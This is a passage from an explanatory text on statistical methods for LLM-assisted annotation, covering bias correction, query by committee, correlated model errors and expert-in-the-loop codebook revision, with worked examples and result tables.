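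On the survey and the income data, choosing checks by estimated error did worse than choosing them at random after a short burn-in and better after a long one. The robust method did at least as well as both throughout. As the burn-in grew, the robust method's ρ fell, which moved it away from random checks.

The text experiments used GPT-4o's labels and its stated confidence in each. They estimated the share of news articles that lean right and the share of headlines with misinformation, and tested whether hedging makes an online request seem more polite. Stated confidence was often too high, and querying the expert in proportion to stated doubt frequently gave wide intervals. The robust method was almost never worse than either alternative, and in some cases was much better than both.

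The result still depends on how far the researcher assumes the error estimates could be off. Li and colleagues set this limit by cross-validation and acknowledge that a poor choice can leave the rule too close to random checking or too far from it. If the burn-in contains none of the model's confident errors, the researcher cannot tell from the data how much caution is necessary.

### Sharing bias estimates across studies

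So far every estimate has needed its own expert labels. A researcher with many similar estimates can learn from all of them how large the model's bias usually is. *Empirical Bayes Rebiasing* (Ling, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a set of tasks, each with a precise but biased estimate from a model and a noisy estimate of that bias from a few human labels. The usual correction subtracts the whole bias estimate, which adds all of its noise to the result.

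Their method treats the biases of the different tasks as draws from one distribution. In the simplest version this distribution is normal with mean zero and variance A. If the bias estimate b̂ has variance τ², the method subtracts only

A / (A + τ²) × b̂

The hospital used this same formula when it subtracted three quarters of the difference between resident and physician. The variance of the bias was given in that example, but here the program estimates it from all the tasks together.

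Suppose a model's bias has a standard deviation of 3 points across tasks. In one task, the bias estimated from human labels is 6 points, with a standard error of 6. The method subtracts 9/(9 + 36), or one fifth, of that estimate, which is 1.2 points. The remaining uncertainty about the bias has a standard deviation of 2.7 points, compared with 6 after a full correction.

Ling and colleagues tested the method on 298 pairs of language models from LM Arena, a website where people choose the better of two answers. For each pair, they estimated how often people preferred one model to the other. A program that predicts human preferences supplied the machine labels, and the method could use human choices for a fifth of the data. The intervals were supposed to miss the true value 10% of the time.

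| Method | Intervals that missed the true value | Width compared with human labels alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap labels without correction | 65% | not reported in the text |
| Partial correction, normal distribution | 11% | 25% narrower |
| Partial correction, flexible distribution | 15% | 29% narrower |

The version with the normal distribution also gave intervals 23% narrower than those from an improved form of prediction-powered inference. In a second test, on the average ratings of 200 food products, the flexible version gave intervals 48% narrower than those from human labels alone and missed the true value 3.7% of the time.

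Partial correction gives shorter intervals by assuming that the biases come from a common distribution that doesn't depend on how precise each estimate is. Full correction doesn't need this assumption. The guarantee for partial correction covers the whole set of tasks on average. If the model has a small bias on 199 products and a large one on the last, partial correction could leave much of that large bias in place. A researcher who cares about one particular result may prefer the full correction and its wider interval.

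### When one model estimate is as good as several people

In some studies, the researcher wants to know how a group of people would judge a comment on average, so no single expert's answer counts as correct and any one member of the group is a noisy source. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, used 120 online comments that at least 50 members of the relevant group had rated as toxic or not. They asked language models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each comment toxic.

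For women's judgments, a single estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings. The ratings are unbiased, because their average is by definition the target, but each is only a yes or a no. If a share p of the group finds a comment toxic, one person's answer has a variance of p(1 − p) and the average of k answers has a variance of p(1 − p)/k. The model is the better source if

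bias² + variance of the model's estimate < p(1 − p)/k

A model can easily meet this condition when k is small. For a comment that 30% of women find toxic, the average of four ratings has a standard error of 23 percentage points. A model that is typically off by 23 points is therefore as good as four people, although few researchers would call it accurate. With 50 ratings, the standard error falls to 6.5 points. Asking the same model repeatedly helped only a little, because its answers hardly varied and its bias remained.

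The comparison also depends on the group. In a second dataset, the model that Amin and colleagues tested made larger errors as they asked about more specific groups, and its errors were generally larger for less common groups. People were better than most of the models at predicting how non-binary people's judgments of individual comments would differ from men's. Letting a model reason at length before answering could increase its bias, apparently because it began applying a definition of toxicity instead of estimating how people would react.

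A rating that is too noisy to replace the model's estimate for one comment can still help correct the model's average. Suppose the model's estimates are 10 points too high on average, and a researcher collects one person's rating for each of 400 random comments. Each difference between rating and estimate has a standard deviation of about 50 points, but the average difference has a standard error of 2.5 points, so the bias is easy to detect. The corrected estimator remains unbiased because it doesn't need any individual rating to be accurate. But the raters' noise adds to s², so under the best query rule, researchers ask more often about comments on which people disagree.

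## Asking the expert where several models disagree

Zrnic and Candès used either the model's stated uncertainty or a second model trained on expert labels to choose which labels to check. A researcher with several language models can instead have each model label every item, then ask the expert to label the items on which the models disagree.

Asking the expert about items on which several models disagree is a form of query by committee. Models trained on the same expert labels tend to disagree on items that those labels leave open. Language models working from written instructions disagree because at least one has made a mistake or because the instructions allow more than one answer. Sending only disputed items to the expert makes sense if the models are right whenever they agree and the expert's label resolves their disagreements.

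With more than two models, some disputes are wider than others. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, rank items by *vote entropy*, a measure they credit to a 1999 paper by Argamon-Engelson and Dagan:

D = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c / log₂ n

Here n is the number of models and p_c is the share of them that chose label c. With six models, D is 0 if all agree, 0.25 if five agree and one differs, 0.39 if they split three against three, and 1 if they give six different labels.

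### Three models that are each wrong on 10% of items

Suppose three models sort items into two classes, and each is wrong on 10% of them. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 0.9³ = 72.9% of items and all three are wrong on 0.1³ = 0.1%. They disagree on the remaining 27%. If they all make the same errors, they never disagree, and all three are wrong on 10% of the items.

In the table's intermediate case, all three models are wrong on the same 5% of items, and their other errors are independent. The errors of any two models then have a correlation of 0.47.

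| Errors | Models disagree | Majority wrong | All three wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 27% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Half shared | 14% | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| All shared | 0% | 10% | 10% |

When the models' errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 10% of the disputed items and only about 0.1% of the unanimous ones, so the expert's time is best spent on disputes. When half of the errors are shared, the majority is wrong on 5.3% of disputed items and 5.8% of unanimous ones, so an expert who checked only disputes would find slightly fewer mistakes per query than one who checked items at random.

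We can't tell from the disagreement rate which case applies. On every disputed item, at least one model is wrong, so a disagreement rate of 27% means that the three models' average error rate is at least 9%. But the disagreement rate doesn't put a useful upper limit on the average error rate, because the models may all be wrong on any number of the items they agree on.

### How often language models make the same mistake

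In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models tested on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices among the wrong options. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

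These percentages are the share of joint mistakes in which both models give the same wrong answer, not the share of all questions that both get wrong. A committee of two would miss these mistakes, because it asks the expert only when the models disagree. With two classes there is only one wrong answer, so the committee would miss every joint mistake.

Two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions and gave the same wrong answer to nearly all of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

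More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers. According to the regression that Kim and colleagues fitted to the Helm data, when two models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. This rises to 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company adds only about two percentage points.

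For two models with error rate p and error correlation r, the share of items that both get wrong is

p² + r p(1 − p)

The three strong judges that Hossain and colleagues tested have an error rate p of about 8%, and the correlation r between two judges' errors is 0.56. Two such judges are both wrong on 4.8% of items and disagree on 6.5%. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong on 0.6% and disagree on 15%.

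Different instructions to a single model may produce even less variety. In a preliminary test, He and colleagues had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, label 825 remarks by math tutors twice, imitating a different expert each time. The two sets of labels matched the experts' agreed labels on only 40% and 41% of remarks, but differed on only 110 remarks. Based on the reported accuracies, about 56% of the labels were wrong on the 715 remarks where the two sets agreed.

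### Checking models against people

People can join the committee or serve as its reference, but this helps only if their mistakes differ from the models'. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test of whether a language model can replace one human annotator. The test repeatedly draws a sample of items with three human labels each, replaces one label with the model's, and compares agreement before and after. By default, the model passes if the replacement increases disagreement by less than a tenth, at a 5% significance level.

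Omar and colleagues simulated a bias that people and the model shared. Each item had one tempting wrong label, and annotators who made an error chose it at least half of the time. Models that were noisier than the people still passed in fewer than 5% of runs. But the simulated annotators shared only a preference for the tempting label and didn't all err on the same items, so most of their errors still showed up as disagreement.

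The test can give the wrong result when the human annotators all err on the same items. Suppose several physicians all miss the faint nodules on 10% of scans, and each also makes random slips on 2% of scans. Any two of them disagree on about 4% of scans. A model with the same blind spot and slip rate leaves that figure unchanged, so the model passes if the sample is large enough. A model that sees the faint nodules fails, because it raises the average disagreement among three labels, two from physicians and one from the model, to about 10%. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot detect errors that the model shares with the human annotators.

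The test did well on photographs whose reference labels didn't come from the annotators. It passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 less accurate ones. The annotators were right 94% of the time on these photographs, which left little room for a shared error.

### Rewriting instructions for tutoring transcripts

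He and colleagues used disagreement to improve a *codebook*, the written definitions and rules that a labeler follows. Their project sorts what tutors say in online math lessons into 29 categories, such as giving a hint, plus "none". Two experienced math educators had written an early codebook, then spent six months revising it as they labeled remarks and discussed their disagreements.

For the experiment, six models from six companies applied the early codebook to 6,595 remarks from 165 sessions that the experts hadn't seen. The experts then took part in three workflows, in each of which GPT-5.6 Sol helped revise the early codebook:

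- In *Codebook Verifying*, the model proposed changes based on the disputed remarks, and the experts accepted, rejected or edited them. Each expert reviewed six categories.
- In *Question Answering*, the model wrote questions about recurring disputes, and each expert answered 36 of them without seeing the remarks.
- In *Rationale Labeling*, each expert labeled 60 disputed remarks and explained each choice, and the model turned the labels and explanations into rules.

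The six models then applied each codebook to a test set of 4,032 remarks from 110 other sessions. The experts had already agreed on labels for these remarks. The table shows the best version of each workflow. The last column gives the F-score for the ten categories on which the models disagreed most.

| Codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy | F-score, most disputed categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early codebook | not reported | 53.4% | 0.30 |
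| Revised by the model alone | none | 53.1% | 0.32 |
| Codebook Verifying | 53 minutes | 53.7% | 0.35 |
| Question Answering | 179 minutes | 60.5% | 0.53 |
| Rationale Labeling | 169 minutes | 64.9% | 0.57 |
| Experts' final codebook | about 300 hours | 57.8% | 0.43 |

(The accuracies are averages over eight ways of combining the six models' labels. The 300 hours are the experts' own estimate for the whole project.)

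With Rationale Labeling, 120 expert labels and explanations raised the number of correct labels in the test set by about 460. The gain exceeded the number of expert labels because the rules drawn from the explanations also applied to remarks that nobody had checked. The model's unaided revision brought no such improvement. He et al. suggest that without expert guidance, the model could only guess which side of a dispute was right.

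The comparison with 300 hours of work is too favorable to the short workflows. The experts began them only after finishing the final codebook, so their explanations drew on six months of experience with the task, including labeling the test set. The workflows differed in how many categories they could change. Rationale Labeling revised 24 entries in the codebook, while most versions of Question Answering revised 12. He and colleagues also note that they studied one project with two experts.

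No workflow gave the experts randomly chosen remarks, so the experiment doesn't show that disputed remarks were the best ones to ask about. Explanations of 120 random labels might have helped as much. Even in Rationale Labeling, the program first chose remarks that covered as many competing categories as possible, and used vote entropy only to break ties.

Some indirect evidence supports asking the expert where models disagree. When three models labeled the 825 remarks from the early stage of the project, their majority label was less accurate on remarks where they disagreed more. But many errors occurred in categories with little disagreement. For the ten least disputed categories, which covered more than half of the test set, the F-score was only 0.66 with the early codebook and 0.73 after Rationale Labeling.

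### Disputes over ambiguous items

Some of the models' disagreement probably came from remarks that fit more than one category. The experts also disagreed at first on 336 of the 825 early remarks (41%). In the test set, 6.1% of remarks had more than one agreed label, but He and colleagues counted only the first as correct.

An expert label is worth less on items where experts themselves disagree. Suppose six models split three against three on each of two items, so both items have the same vote entropy. Every expert would label the first item A, but on the second, 60% would say A and 40% would say B. A coin toss between the two labels gives the experts' most common answer half of the time. One expert label raises this to 100% on the first item, a gain of 50 percentage points, but only to 60% on the second, a gain of 10. Taking the majority label from three experts raises it only to about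 65% on the second item.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, try to separate ambiguity from model error. Two graduate students labeled a small sample of items from four educational tasks, using the same instructions as the model. If the students' labels differ from the reference labels on a share h of items and the model's labels differ on a share m, the method attributes

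hm / (h + m)

to ambiguity in the task and the rest of m to the model. It does this separately for labels that are one step off on an ordered scale and for larger errors.

GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks. The part attributed to ambiguity changed by less than one percentage point on each task, so nearly all of the improvement came from the part attributed to the model. Xu and colleagues conclude that better models and prompts do little about ambiguity. (They call errors from ambiguity "systematic" and the model's own errors "random", but a model that misreads one kind of remark every time has a bias in the sense used here.)

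The formula accounts for some of this stability. Suppose the students are wrong on 20% of items and a newer model cuts the error rate from 30% to 20%. The part attributed to ambiguity falls only from 12% to 10%, while the model's part falls from 18% to 10%. As long as the model makes at least as many errors as the students, at most a quarter of any drop in its error rate comes from the part attributed to ambiguity. The formula also uses only the two error rates, so its result is the same whether the students and the model failed on the same items or on different ones, and it can't identify which disputed items are ambiguous.

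A researcher could learn more about why the models disagree by having two experts independently label some of the disputed items. If the experts agree, the models are probably at fault. If they differ, they may need to clarify the instructions before labeling more items. Examples can help clarify the instructions when the difficulty is where to draw a line. On one task that Xu and colleagues studied, most human errors were one step off on the scale, and optimizing the prompt with 200 labeled examples improved the model's accuracy substantially. On another task, where most human errors were larger, changing the prompt helped very little.

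### Adding random checks

Suppose the three models with 10% error rates label 1,000 items and an expert can check 200 of them. A mixed rule uses up to 150 checks on disputed items and the rest on randomly chosen unanimous ones. The table shows how many wrong majority labels the expert corrects on average under each rule, assuming the expert is always right.

| | Independent errors | Half shared | All shared |
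|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong majority labels at the start | 28 | 58 | 100 |
| Corrected by checking disputed items only | 20 | 7 | 0 |
| Corrected by checking random items only | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| Corrected by the mixed rule | 15 | 11 | 20 |

Checking only random items misses most of the errors among the disputed items, while checking only disputed items never finds an error that all three models share. The mixed rule finds some of both kinds and does reasonably well in all three cases, which helps because the researcher doesn't know in advance how many errors the models share.

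In the half-shared case, only 142 items are disputed, which leaves 58 checks for the unanimous ones. Those 58 checks have about a 97% chance of finding at least one shared error and find three or four on average. As with the hidden group of mislabeled scans, the gain is much larger if these errors have a recognizable cause. Random checks also give every unanimous item a known chance of getting an expert label, which the corrected estimator for research data requires.

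If the random checks keep finding errors, the researcher can move more of the budget to unanimous items. If all 58 checks confirm the models' labels, the researcher can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of the 858 unanimous labels, or about 43, are wrong.
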